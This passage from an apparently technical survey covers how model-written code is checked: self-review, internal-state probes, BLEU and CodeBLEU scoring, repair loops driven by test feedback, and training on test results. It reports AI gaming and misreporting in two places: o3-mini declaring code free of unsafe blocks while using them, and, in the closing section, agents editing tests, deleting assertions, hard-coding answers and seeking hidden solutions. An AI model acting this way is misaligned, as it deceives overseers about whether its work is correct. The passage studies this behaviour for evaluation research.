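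o3-mini also often put `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a program, which declares that the program contains no unsafe code, and left unsafe blocks further down. This habit is easier to assess, because compiling the program is enough to show that the declaration is false.

A model can also run its code and accurately report that all its tests passed even though the program gives wrong answers, because the tests it chose don't detect its mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 249 failed submissions from agents running six different models, and how the agents' own checks missed the errors. The programs were for finite element analysis, which calculates quantities such as the stress in a structure by dividing it into small pieces. Some checks left out relevant shapes or loads. Others tested only general properties that a wrong program can also have. For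 `sum`, such a check might test whether doubling every element doubles the total. The version that starts at `a[1]` passes it.

### Signals inside the model

A model may compute more about a program than its verdict conveys. Several methods try to predict correctness from the model's probabilities or internal state, without running the program. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested five measures of uncertainty on three small code models. Most were only weakly related to whether the code was correct. The best measure drew several samples and used the probability that the model assigned to its answer being true.

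As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Campos and colleagues recorded this state just before the model gave its yes-or-no verdict on a program. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the verdict was right, using test results to determine which verdicts were right.

They also tried to isolate the part of the state that controls the verdict. This method takes the hidden states of two programs, *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*), and replaces the first with

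*h*(*b*) + *RR*<sup>T</sup>(*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*)).

Here *R* is a matrix whose six columns pick out six directions in the hidden state. The formula copies the values along those directions from program *s* to program *b* and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Training adjusts *R* until the model gives program *b* the verdict for *s*. A second classifier then takes only those six values as input.

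To score a signal, Campos and colleagues used the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-Coder, the results were:

| Signal | Same programming language | Different language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Whole hidden state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
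| Six directions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The hidden state contains more information about the verdict's reliability than the model's confidence does, and the six directions keep most of that information when the language changes. A change of benchmark can eliminate the advantage. In the reverse transfer, from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the six directions scored 0.70 and confidence scored 0.67. For gpt-oss, the six directions were no better than the whole state even when only the language changed.

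Predicting whether the program itself was correct transferred better between benchmarks, largely because the classifiers detected hard problems. Among several solutions to the same problem, they ranked a correct one above an incorrect one only 58% to 64% of the time when the language changed. This is too weak for choosing a solution but may help to decide which problems to test first. Rakasi and colleagues similarly conclude that their measures are most useful for deciding when to run more resource-intensive checks. Training the classifiers also requires programs that somebody has already tested.

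### How far the old finding still holds

The claim that models cannot correct themselves goes back to experiments by Huang and colleagues, who tested models from around 2023 on reasoning tasks. Without outside feedback, self-correction often failed and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. Stechly and colleagues later reported similar limits in planning and other reasoning tasks. Cai and colleagues point out that these findings concern particular models, prompts and tasks, and do not show a general inability. Small models still have the problem. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain length, longer attempts at self-correction were associated with lower accuracy, although this may be because harder questions lead to longer attempts.

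Most of the later evidence also comes from models well behind the current ones, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and o3-mini. Campos and colleagues also limited their models to one-word verdicts. They prevented gpt-oss from reasoning first because that would have taken about 1,100 extra tokens (words or parts of words) per program, and they report that skipping this step made it somewhat less accurate. The benchmarks are dated too. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a model solved all 164 HumanEval tasks at the first attempt, by the benchmark's original tests. Self-critique cannot raise that score, and a reviewer as strict as GPT-4o could lower it.

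Few results cover frontier models, and none measure self-critique directly. In Momeu and Sen's audits, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were nearly always right about memory errors, even untested ones, but they were reading other people's code. But in the curl scan, most of the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview "confirmed" by rereading were documented limits of curl. The model had misjudged what curl is meant to do, which is harder to learn from source code than whether an index is in range.

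This suggests that the old finding has weakened most for errors that careful reading can reveal. A current model would very likely notice `i <= n` in `sum`. Better reading cannot supply facts that are missing from the text, such as how a compiler treats an undefined operation or what the user wanted. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the author's mistakes, but it lacks those facts too. A model judge does much better when given real output, as when one sorted crash reports by comparing three versions of a program.

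### What reading can assess and running cannot

Some properties of code have no effect on its behaviour. If someone renames `s` to `q7` in `sum` and deletes the line breaks, every test gives the same result, but the function is harder to read. Many of the instructions in Tang's experiments concerned such properties, including a ban on a particular library. A script can enforce a ban, though Tang's script needed several corrections. Judging whether a name is helpful or a comment is clear takes a reader. A model can be that reader, but Campos and colleagues cite earlier work in which renaming variables changed models' verdicts on whether code was correct, which names should not affect.

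A model that reads the code can also raise questions about intent that a test suite leaves out, such as what `sum` should do if the total overflows. The risk is that it invents requirements, as happened in Jin and Chen's study. Asking about overflow is useful, but rejecting the function over it is a mistake if the precondition already excludes such totals.

Sometimes a reviewer cannot run the code, for example because it needs unavailable hardware or belongs to a program that does not compile yet. A model's reading may then be the best check available besides static analysis. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to cite the exact requirement that the code violates and to give a concrete failing input. If an objection to `sum` includes the array {4, 5, 6} and `n = 3`, a person can work through that case by hand, and a harness can test it as soon as the code runs.

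## Scoring output by its similarity to a reference: BLEU and CodeBLEU

Another way to judge a model's code is to compare its text with a known good answer, which requires no compiler, test inputs or reviewer. The best-known metric of this kind, BLEU, comes from machine translation. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed scoring a translation by how much it overlaps with translations written by people. Researchers later applied the same score to code, using a human-written program as the reference.

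### BLEU on the loop from `sum`

BLEU splits both texts into tokens, which in code are names, numbers and symbols. It then counts n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive tokens, and calculates a precision for each *n* from 1 to 4:

*p*<sub>*n*</sub> = (n-grams in the candidate that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the candidate).

Each n-gram in the candidate counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. Without clipping, a candidate of 20 semicolons would have a *p*<sub>1</sub> of 1 against any program that contains a semicolon. If the reference has three semicolons, clipping reduces *p*<sub>1</sub> to 3/20.

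A very short candidate can still have high precisions, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP. For a candidate of *c* tokens and a reference of *r* tokens, BP is 1 if the candidate is longer, and otherwise

BP = *e*<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup>.

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by this penalty:

BLEU = BP × (*p*<sub>1</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>3</sub> *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>.

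It ranges from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. Suppose the reference is the loop from `sum`, written on one line:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
```

This has 20 tokens, so it has 19 pairs, 18 triples and 17 sequences of four. Changing `<` to `<=` spoils one token, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and the score is

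(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.86.

AddressSanitizer reports an error in this loop as soon as it reads past the array. Three other candidates show what else affects the score:

| Candidate | Behaviour | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | *p*<sub>3</sub> | *p*<sub>4</sub> | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) s += a[i];` | reads out of bounds | 19/20 | 17/19 | 15/18 | 13/17 | 1 | 0.86 |
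| `for (j = 0; j < n; j++) s += a[j];` | correct | 16/20 | 11/19 | 6/18 | 3/17 | 1 | 0.41 |
| `s += a[i];` | adds one element | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| `while (n--) s += *a++;` | correct | 8/11 | 2/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0.44 | 0 |

Renaming `i` to `j` doesn't change what the program does, but it lowers the score by more than half. The `while` loop counts `n` down to zero and moves the pointer `a` along the array, which is safe because the function has its own copies of both. This loop shares no sequence of four tokens with the reference, so *p*<sub>4</sub> and the whole product are 0. Smoothing avoids such zeros. One common method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub> and *p*<sub>4</sub>, which raises the score of the `while` loop to 0.11. Zeros are also rarer when BLEU is used as intended, with the counts added up over a whole test set. But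 neither change would make the correct loops score higher than the faulty one.

### What CodeBLEU adds

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, objected that BLEU treats code as a string of words and ignores its structure. Their metric is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU<sub>weight</sub> + γ · Match<sub>ast</sub> + δ · Match<sub>df</sub>.

- BLEU<sub>weight</sub> uses single tokens only and gives keywords such as `for` and `int` five times the weight of other tokens.
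- Match<sub>ast</sub> compares syntax trees, which represent how a program's expressions and statements nest. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. CodeBLEU first removes the leaves of both trees, so that names don't matter.
- Match<sub>df</sub> compares data flow, meaning which variables each variable gets its value from. It is the share of the reference's links that the candidate also has, after both programs' variables have received standard names.

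CodeBLEU's data-flow comparison can detect errors that its other parts miss. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should return the mean of an array returns `x` instead of `y`. BLEU gives it 95 out of 100 and the syntax trees match completely, but the data flow differs because the returned value comes from the wrong variable.

The off-by-one error in `sum` is of a different kind. The operator `<` is a leaf of the syntax tree, so the trees are identical once the leaves are gone. Every variable also gets its value from the same place as before. Both structural parts are therefore 1, and BLEU<sub>weight</sub> is 23/24. With equal weights, the faulty loop scores

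(0.86 + 0.96 + 1 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.95.

Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which raise the faulty loop's score to 0.98. The correct loop with `j` scores 0.81 with equal weights and 0.92 with the recommended ones. CodeBLEU removes most of the penalty for renaming a variable, but it still scores the faulty loop higher than the correct one, and higher than BLEU did.

### Agreement with people and with tests

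A metric can still be useful if it is right on average. Researchers have tested this by comparing scores with people's opinions of the code and with the results of running it.

Ren and colleagues compared both metrics with the opinions of ten programmers, who rated the output of several systems from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java to C# and fixing bugs. The correlation with these ratings was between 0.97 and 0.98 for CodeBLEU and between 0.92 and 0.97 for BLEU, where 1 is perfect. But each correlation is based on the average scores of only three or four systems, and with so few, almost any metric that puts them in the right order will have a high correlation.

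The bug-fixing results also show that a system can get a high BLEU score while fixing bugs poorly. The weakest system scored 90 out of 100, but only 3% of its outputs matched the reference exactly, and the programmers gave it an average rating of 1.4. A function with a small bug is almost identical to the repaired version, so a system that leaves the bug in place scores well.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) also compared metrics with human judgment, and examined more carefully how large a difference in scores has to be to be meaningful. Developers graded short Python answers to programming questions from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A second dataset contained longer classes for cards in the video game Hearthstone. To get enough comparisons, the study created artificial models by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. On the short answers, no metric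 reliably identified the model that people preferred if the scores were less than 5 points apart on a scale of 100. For the game cards, the threshold was 2 points. Papers had claimed progress based on smaller differences. The best metric overall was ChrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of tokens.

Averaging BLEU scores can also hide how often a model is right. One of the questions was how to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c'. The answer `set(['a','b','b'])` doesn't join anything and has the wrong letters, but it has a BLEU score of 48. A model that always gave wrong answers with this score would have about the same average as one that gave perfect answers half the time and scored zero otherwise.

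Comparisons of BLEU scores with test results go back to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced HumanEval and an early OpenAI model called Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They compared the BLEU scores of the model's solutions that passed the tests with the scores of those that failed. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean more working programs, and argued for unit tests, which programmers already use to judge each other's code.

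Later metrics compare meanings instead of exact tokens. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model trained on code to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding code. It matches each token in one program with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. This gives `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` credit for both computing a square root, even though they share only the token `x`.

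Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with both standards. They used the grades that Evtikhiev and Sokolov had collected for short Python answers, and test results for Codex's solutions to HumanEval in four languages. The numbers below are Kendall correlations, which measure how often two rankings agree:

| Metric | Human grades | Tests, Java | Tests, C++ | Tests, Python | Tests, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
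| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| ChrF | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

To measure how well the metrics predict test results, Zhou and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem. A correlation of 0.42 means that when one of two solutions is correct and the other is wrong, the metric scores the correct one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BLEU does so 56% of the time in C++. CodeBLEU predicted human grades no better than plain BLEU, despite its extra parts.

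Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested CodeBERTScore on programs by ten newer models and found a correlation of only 0.16 with passing the tests. This isn't directly comparable with 0.42, because it is a different statistic and pools solutions to different problems. But a much simpler measure, which counts the characters one would have to change to turn the program into the reference, did slightly better on the same programs, at 0.19.

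Naik found a much stronger correlation, 0.72, between CodeBERTScore and this character count, and suggests using the metric to estimate how much editing a program needs. But both measure similarity to the same reference. Turning the `while` loop into the `for` loop would take a lot of editing, but a programmer who wants a working function would not need to edit the `while` loop.

### Small changes that break a program

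Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, looked for the reason behind these weak correlations. They compared Python programs with three kinds of alternative: a faster program that does the same thing, a program for a different problem, and a mutant that gave a different result on every test input. Besides CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore, they tested CrystalBLEU, which ignores the most common n-grams, and CodeScore, a model trained to predict how many tests a program will pass. The average scores were:

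| Metric | Equivalent program | Program for another problem | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four metrics can distinguish equivalent programs from unrelated ones, the test CrystalBLEU's developers used, but they give their highest scores to the mutants. In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether a word is a palindrome. Changing `!=` to `==` makes the function wrong but leaves its text 99% similar to the original by Dristi and Dwyer's measure. A correct one-line version is only 48% similar.

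These pairs are deliberately difficult. Many of the wrong programs that models write look less like the reference than a mutant does, which helps explain why the correlations in ordinary use are weak but still positive. Dristi and Dwyer also found that training a version of CodeScore on such pairs reduced its error on new pairs of the same kind by about 85%. But the training needed correct labels, which they got by running both programs in each pair on at least a thousand generated inputs.

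A metric can also become misleading when people try to improve the score. In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023) raised ChatGPT's CodeBLEU score for writing Java methods from 28 to 50 by changing the prompt. The references used standard names such as `arg0` and `loc0`, so they told ChatGPT to use these names too. They also gave it a list of the functions that each reference called. The list may have helped ChatGPT understand the task, but the names could only make its answers look more like the references.

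They then checked 100 of the resulting methods by hand, and only 31 did the same thing as the reference. For translation from C# to Java, their best prompt scored slightly lower on CodeBLEU, at 49, but 59 of 100 programs were equivalent. Someone comparing only the scores would have thought the two sets of programs were about equally good.

### Current use, including for specifications

Running tests has since become the usual way to evaluate new code models. *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation* (2025) calls it the de facto standard and says earlier research found that reference-based scores are negatively correlated with correctness. The claim about correlation is too strong, since the correlations above are all positive.

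Similarity scores are still common as a supplement to tests. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluations. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses tests as its main measure and adds CodeBLEU to measure how closely the code resembles the reference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) does the same for translation and warns that a high CodeBLEU score does not guarantee equivalent behaviour.

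*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gives a fuller justification for reporting CodeBLEU alongside test results, which is that a program that fails every test may still be close to a solution. They compare each program with at least three references and use the highest score, so a correct but unusual program is less likely to score badly. They considered scoring only failed programs, but then each model would have been scored on a different set of problems, and models that failed on longer problems would have been at a disadvantage. They report that CodeBLEU ranked the models in broadly the same order as the tests did. CodeBLEU may therefore be acceptable for comparing models, but that doesn't make it a good test of a single program.

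Similarity still has a larger role in automated code review. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) reviews models that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. It lists BLEU scores of 69% to 82%, although only 12% to 30% of the revisions matched the human one exactly. It recommends using BLEU only to compare models with each other or with a suitable baseline. The unrevised code would be an obvious baseline, because revisions usually leave most of it unchanged.

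Similarity is also the most common measure for model-written oracles, as Mughal and Bilal found. For specifications, it can be even more misleading than for programs, because they are short and depend heavily on single symbols. The memory specification of `sum` contains the condition `0i32 <= i && i < n`. Two alternatives would score as follows:

| Condition | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `0i32 <= i && i <= n` | demands one element too many | 0.64 |
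| `i < n && 0i32 <= i` | same as the reference | 0 |

The second condition only swaps the two halves, but this breaks up every sequence of four tokens. A solver could easily prove that it is equivalent to the reference. Similarity scores have the same weakness with theorem statements, since omitting a single word, such as "non-empty" in the extreme value theorem, hardly changes the text but can make the statement false.

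### Code and comments that cannot be run

The main argument for similarity scores is that they are quick and easy to use. BLEU takes a fraction of a second and works the same way in every programming language. Tests need a working build and someone to write them. Chen and colleagues also had to build an isolated environment because model-written programs might damage the computer or send data elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues point out that these requirements make frequent testing cumbersome during development. CodeBERTScore needs a graphics processor to run quickly, but it doesn't need tests either.

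Similarity scores also work on fragments. If a model suggests only the first line of the loop in `sum`, there is nothing to run, but BLEU can compare the line with what the programmer eventually wrote. CodeBLEU is less suitable here because an incomplete loop may not parse.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that tests may not distinguish between weak models that fail almost all of them, even though some failing programs are more useful than others. In one of their examples, the task is to remove the `None` values from a dictionary. One answer filters the dictionary but has an extra closing bracket, and another just lists all the values. Both fail, though a programmer could easily repair the first. A similarity score may reflect this difference, but it would also be high for the faulty `sum`, so it is more useful for estimating how much work remains than for deciding whether the code is ready.

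Comments are another case, because they have no effect on what a program does. A metric can compare a model's comment with a human-written one, which is closer to BLEU's original purpose. However, Evtikhiev and Sokolov cite a study by Roy and colleagues on code summaries, which found that score differences of less than two points did not reliably match human judgments and that BLEU was among the worst metrics tested. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) accepts a metric like BLEU as a first rough measure for generated code, but notes that it handles comments poorly and can't assess whether the code works.

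### References behind the tests

Tests often depend on a reference too, since their expected outputs usually come from a known solution. But a test compares only the programs' outputs. If the reference returns 15 for {4, 5, 6}, the `for` loop and the `while` loop both pass because they also return 15, even though their code looks different.

When a problem had too few tests, Nogueira and colleagues used reference solutions to add more. They ran three reference solutions on each new input that a language model generated, and kept the input only if all three gave the same output, which became the expected answer. This protects against a mistake in one solution, but not against a mistake that all three share. Three versions of `sum` that store the total in an `int` would probably all return −2,147,483,648 for the array {2147483647, 1}, and the harness would record that as the correct total.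 A version that used a wider type and returned 2,147,483,648 would then fail the test.

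## Using execution results to revise output and train models

When a program fails a test, the harness can return the result to the model that wrote it. Developers also train models by rewarding them for writing programs that pass tests. In both cases the test influences the program, so passing that same test is weaker evidence that the program is correct.

### The repair loop

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) describes the usual steps: run the program on a test, put any failure messages into a prompt, and let the model try again until it fixes the program or runs out of attempts. With sanitizers and a separate final check added, the loop looks like this:

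```text
program = model(task)
repeat at most k times:
    report = build the program and run the visible tests with sanitizers
    if the report shows no failure, stop
    program = model(task, program, report)
run the hidden tests once on the final program
```

The number of revision rounds needs a limit because a model may never find the fix. CNnotator, for example, stops after six rounds. Every round has to repeat the build and all the tests, because a revision that fixes one failure can cause another.

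The report can contain more or less detail. Suppose the faulty `sum` runs on {4, 5, 6} with `n = 3`, and the next four bytes in memory happen to hold 7. The harness could report the failure in three ways:

| Report | What the model can infer |
|---|---|
| "Failed" | Something is wrong with the program, the test or the build |
| Expected 15 for {4, 5, 6}, got 22 | The total is 7 too large, so the function may have added a number from outside the array |
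| Invalid four-byte read just past a 12-byte array, at `s += a[i]` | The loop reads `a[3]` |

The sanitizer trace is the most helpful for this bug because it gives the file and line. A version that starts at `a[1]` would produce no trace, so the model would need the failing input and the two totals.

Even a bare "failed" lets the harness trigger another attempt. If each independent attempt is right with probability 0.4, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78. Retrying in a loop can therefore almost double the success rate without giving the model any useful information. To show that the content of the feedback helped, an experiment has to compare the loop with the same number of attempts made without feedback.

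### Gains from feedback and gains from extra attempts

Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, combined several kinds of feedback for Java programs. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to 164 short tasks and revised them after compiler errors, failed example tests and warnings from a static analyser. It then revised them again using automatically generated tests, which the tool also strengthened with mutants. Hidden tests judged the program after each stage, and the averages over ten runs were:

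| Stage | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First draft | 117.5 |
| After compiler errors | 125.3 |
| After example tests | 130.4 |
| After static analysis | 130.5 |
| After tests written by the model | 132.5 |
| After tests from the tool EvoSuite | 132.6 |

More than half of the improvement came from making the programs compile. EvoSuite added almost nothing because it takes its expected values from the program's current behaviour.

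The final check was separate, but the baseline had only one attempt at each task, while LLMLOOP could retry up to five times at each stage. When errors persisted, LLMLOOP also raised the model's temperature, which makes the output more random. Some of the gain may therefore come from varied attempts rather than the error messages.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, controlled the starting point more carefully by applying each kind of feedback to the same 465 first drafts. The drafts were Python programs that five models wrote for tasks with a security risk, such as letting a user reach files outside a permitted folder. The hidden tests covered different behaviours from the visible ones, so a model could not pass them by memorising the visible inputs.

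In 252 cases a draft failed a visible test and the model revised it, up to twice. With the raw logs of all failures, 83 programs that had failed the hidden tests passed them after revision, and three got worse. With a short structured report on at most two failures, 80 improved and none got worse. Each format did better than the other in six cases, and they tied in the other 453. The format of the feedback apparently matters little once it describes a concrete failure. But no models retried without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how many programs a second attempt alone would have repaired.

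Liang and colleagues also tried showing the model all the visible tests before it wrote anything, so that the tests served as part of the specification. This raised the success rate on hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The models had one attempt with or without the tests, so extra attempts cannot explain the gain. The success rate rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other two, in one case from 89.1% to 81.8%. In that case, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so a repair loop could not help.

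### Repairing Rust code with Miri

A repair can pass Miri's checks and still make the program do the wrong thing, so a repair loop that uses Miri also needs a check that the program behaves correctly.

In *AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), several model-based agents repair Rust programs with different strategies. One replaces unsafe code with safe code, another adds assertions and a third changes the program's logic. After each change, the system scores the program using Miri's reports and returns to an earlier version if the score gets much worse. When the score settles, another agent works out what the program was meant to do and writes tests for it.

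On a set of programs from Miri's own test suite, all the repairs passed Miri, compared with 75% for GPT-5 working alone. About 92% also passed the check of intended behaviour. The first result shows that the loop reached its target, but Miri was used both to guide the repairs and to evaluate them. The second result has the same limitation, because the agent that wrote the tests inside the loop also decided the final score.

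When Jiang and colleagues assessed that agent, it was right in 85% of cases. It passed 17% of the programs, and more than half of those were faulty. The sample consisted mostly of faulty programs, so this proportion doesn't apply to the final repairs, but it makes the 92% hard to interpret. The comparison with GPT-5 also changes several things at once, including the number of attempts. In one example, AkiraRust needed seven calls to its agents where an older repair loop needed 23, which is weak evidence that well-directed attempts help.

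### Feedback while the model is still writing

A static analyser doesn't run the program, so it can check unfinished code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model the analyser's alerts during generation with giving them afterwards. In the paper's Steering method, the analyser Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it raises an alert, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue.

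They compared this with FDSP, in which the model repairs a finished program using an analyser's report, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own program without an analyser. On 73 tasks that tend to trigger alerts, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had these results:

| Method | Programs that work and are secure | Output tokens, relative to one draft |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 52.5% | 1 |
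| Steering | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 18.3 |

Self-Refine did almost as well as the other two methods, so most of the improvement did not require an analyser. Steering used fewer tokens because the model rewrote only part of each program, but it was slower than FDSP because it ran the analyser after every line. With two older Qwen2.5 models, none of these methods gave a significant improvement. Those models often removed the code that had caused the alert but could not build a working program around the replacement.

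Lunghi and colleagues used another language model, rather than the analysers, to make the final judgement on security. Its verdicts matched those of each of two human experts on just over 70% of a sample, while the experts' verdicts matched each other on only 66%. By the judge model's verdicts, Steering raised the share of working, secure programs by about 12 points. The share of working programs without any analyser alerts rose by 47 points, from 10.0% to 57.1%. Measuring success with the guiding analysers would therefore have overstated the benefit about fourfold.

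### When the feedback is wrong

A repair loop can damage a correct program if the test is wrong. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct programs face this risk when models write both the code and the tests. With GPT-5.2, the ConTested method required changes to an already correct program on an average of 104.6 out of 182 programming problems. After up to 20 rounds of revision, it solved 55.6% of the problems, fewer than the 62.7% that the model solved without revision. The original version of ConTested might have done better because it used a stronger model or a person to correct the tests.

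ExeCRE tries to find a trustworthy source of expected outputs before the loop starts. It has the model write ten simple, slow solutions and runs them on hundreds of random inputs. A majority vote among their outputs can be wrong. Suppose a coupon is valid for orders of at least $25 with at least three items. Of seven programs, three are correct, two require more than $25, and two require more than three items. For an order of exactly $25 with three items, the four faulty programs all reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones.

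ExeCRE therefore estimates each program's error rate from its pattern of agreement with the others over all the inputs. It uses the best program to generate tests only if its estimated reliability is at least 0.95, and otherwise uses the tests that came with the problem. This reduced the number of problems on which the model was told to make unnecessary changes from 104.6 to 14.0, and the model solved 72.8% of the problems. ConTested had the same limit of 20 rounds, so more attempts alone do not explain the difference. With GPT-5.2, about one in nine of the programs ExeCRE used to generate tests was wrong.

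Feedback can also be accurate about the code but conflict with the task. In one set of tasks used by Lunghi and colleagues, a web server had to accept connections from outside its container. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this as a security risk. The prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable from outside the container.

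*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models notice an analyser's false claims about code. Models reviewed C and C++ functions, some with a known vulnerability and some with the vulnerability fixed, along with notes from an analyser. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. For `sum`, a false assurance would be that the faulty loop never reads `a[n]`, and a false alarm would be that the correct loop does.

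With true notes, deepseek-chat correctly identified 75% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of fixed functions that it correctly classified as safe from 67% to 79%. The model's answers contradicted 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao explain that an alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look for the check, while an assurance leads it to stop looking. They found the same asymmetry on average across seven other models, but not in every one.

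The models in Lunghi and colleagues' study obeyed alerts, which seems to contradict this. But the alert about the web server described the code correctly, so checking the line would only have confirmed it. The model had to weigh the alert against the task. Steering also deleted the flagged line each time the alert appeared, up to a limit.

Telling models to verify the analyser's assurances did not reliably help. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on a new set was much smaller and not statistically significant. Checking each note in a separate call and listing the refuted ones worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs of functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

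Like these notes from an analyser, a message that all tests passed is an assurance, and it can mislead. A harness can make this less likely by reporting what it checked, for example that AddressSanitizer reported no errors on arrays of one to five elements, instead of calling the program memory-safe.

### Training on execution results

The repair loop leaves the model unchanged, but reinforcement learning uses the same results to make successful behaviour more likely. CodeRL used unit tests in training, and *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later trained models on the entire loop, including how they respond to failed tests.

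In RLEF, a model has up to three attempts at a competitive programming problem. After each failed attempt it sees the results of the public tests. When it passes them or runs out of attempts, the harness also runs private tests, which the model never sees. The reward is 1 if the final program passes every public and private test and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code costs 0.2. A further term in the reward penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour:

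reward = test result − β log(π / ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to its response, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to the same response, and β sets the size of the penalty. The training algorithm makes a response more likely if its reward was higher than expected.

Gehring and colleagues also compared three attempts with feedback against three independent attempts, which is the comparison missing from most of the repair experiments. The table gives the share of test problems solved:

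| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, revising with feedback worked no better than starting again. After training, both Llama models used feedback well. They repaired far fewer programs when they were given error messages from an unrelated problem, so the content of the feedback mattered. The GPT-4o result is also a reason to suspect that extra attempts account for part of LLMLOOP's improvement, since LLMLOOP was tested with a smaller model from the same family.

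Training on tests has since become standard for coding agents. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that developers collect bug reports and their fixes from public software projects. The agent receives the bug report and the project as it was before the fix, and its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The most useful tasks are ones the model sometimes solves, because if all attempts succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward and the training has nothing to reinforce.

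### Programs that satisfy only the check

A reward for passing tests also reinforces ways of passing that do not solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the only test of `sum` expects 15 for {4, 5, 6}, this version passes:

```c
int sum(int *a, int n) {
    if (n == 3 && a[0] == 4) return 15;
    return 0;
}
```

An agent that can edit the test could also delete the assertion. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists editing tests and deleting assertions among the behaviours seen in coding agents, along with changing expected outputs and choosing patches by reasoning about how the grader works. Gui found that nearly every model tested tried to get hold of the answers to hard problems instead of solving them, even in an environment designed to keep the answers from leaking.

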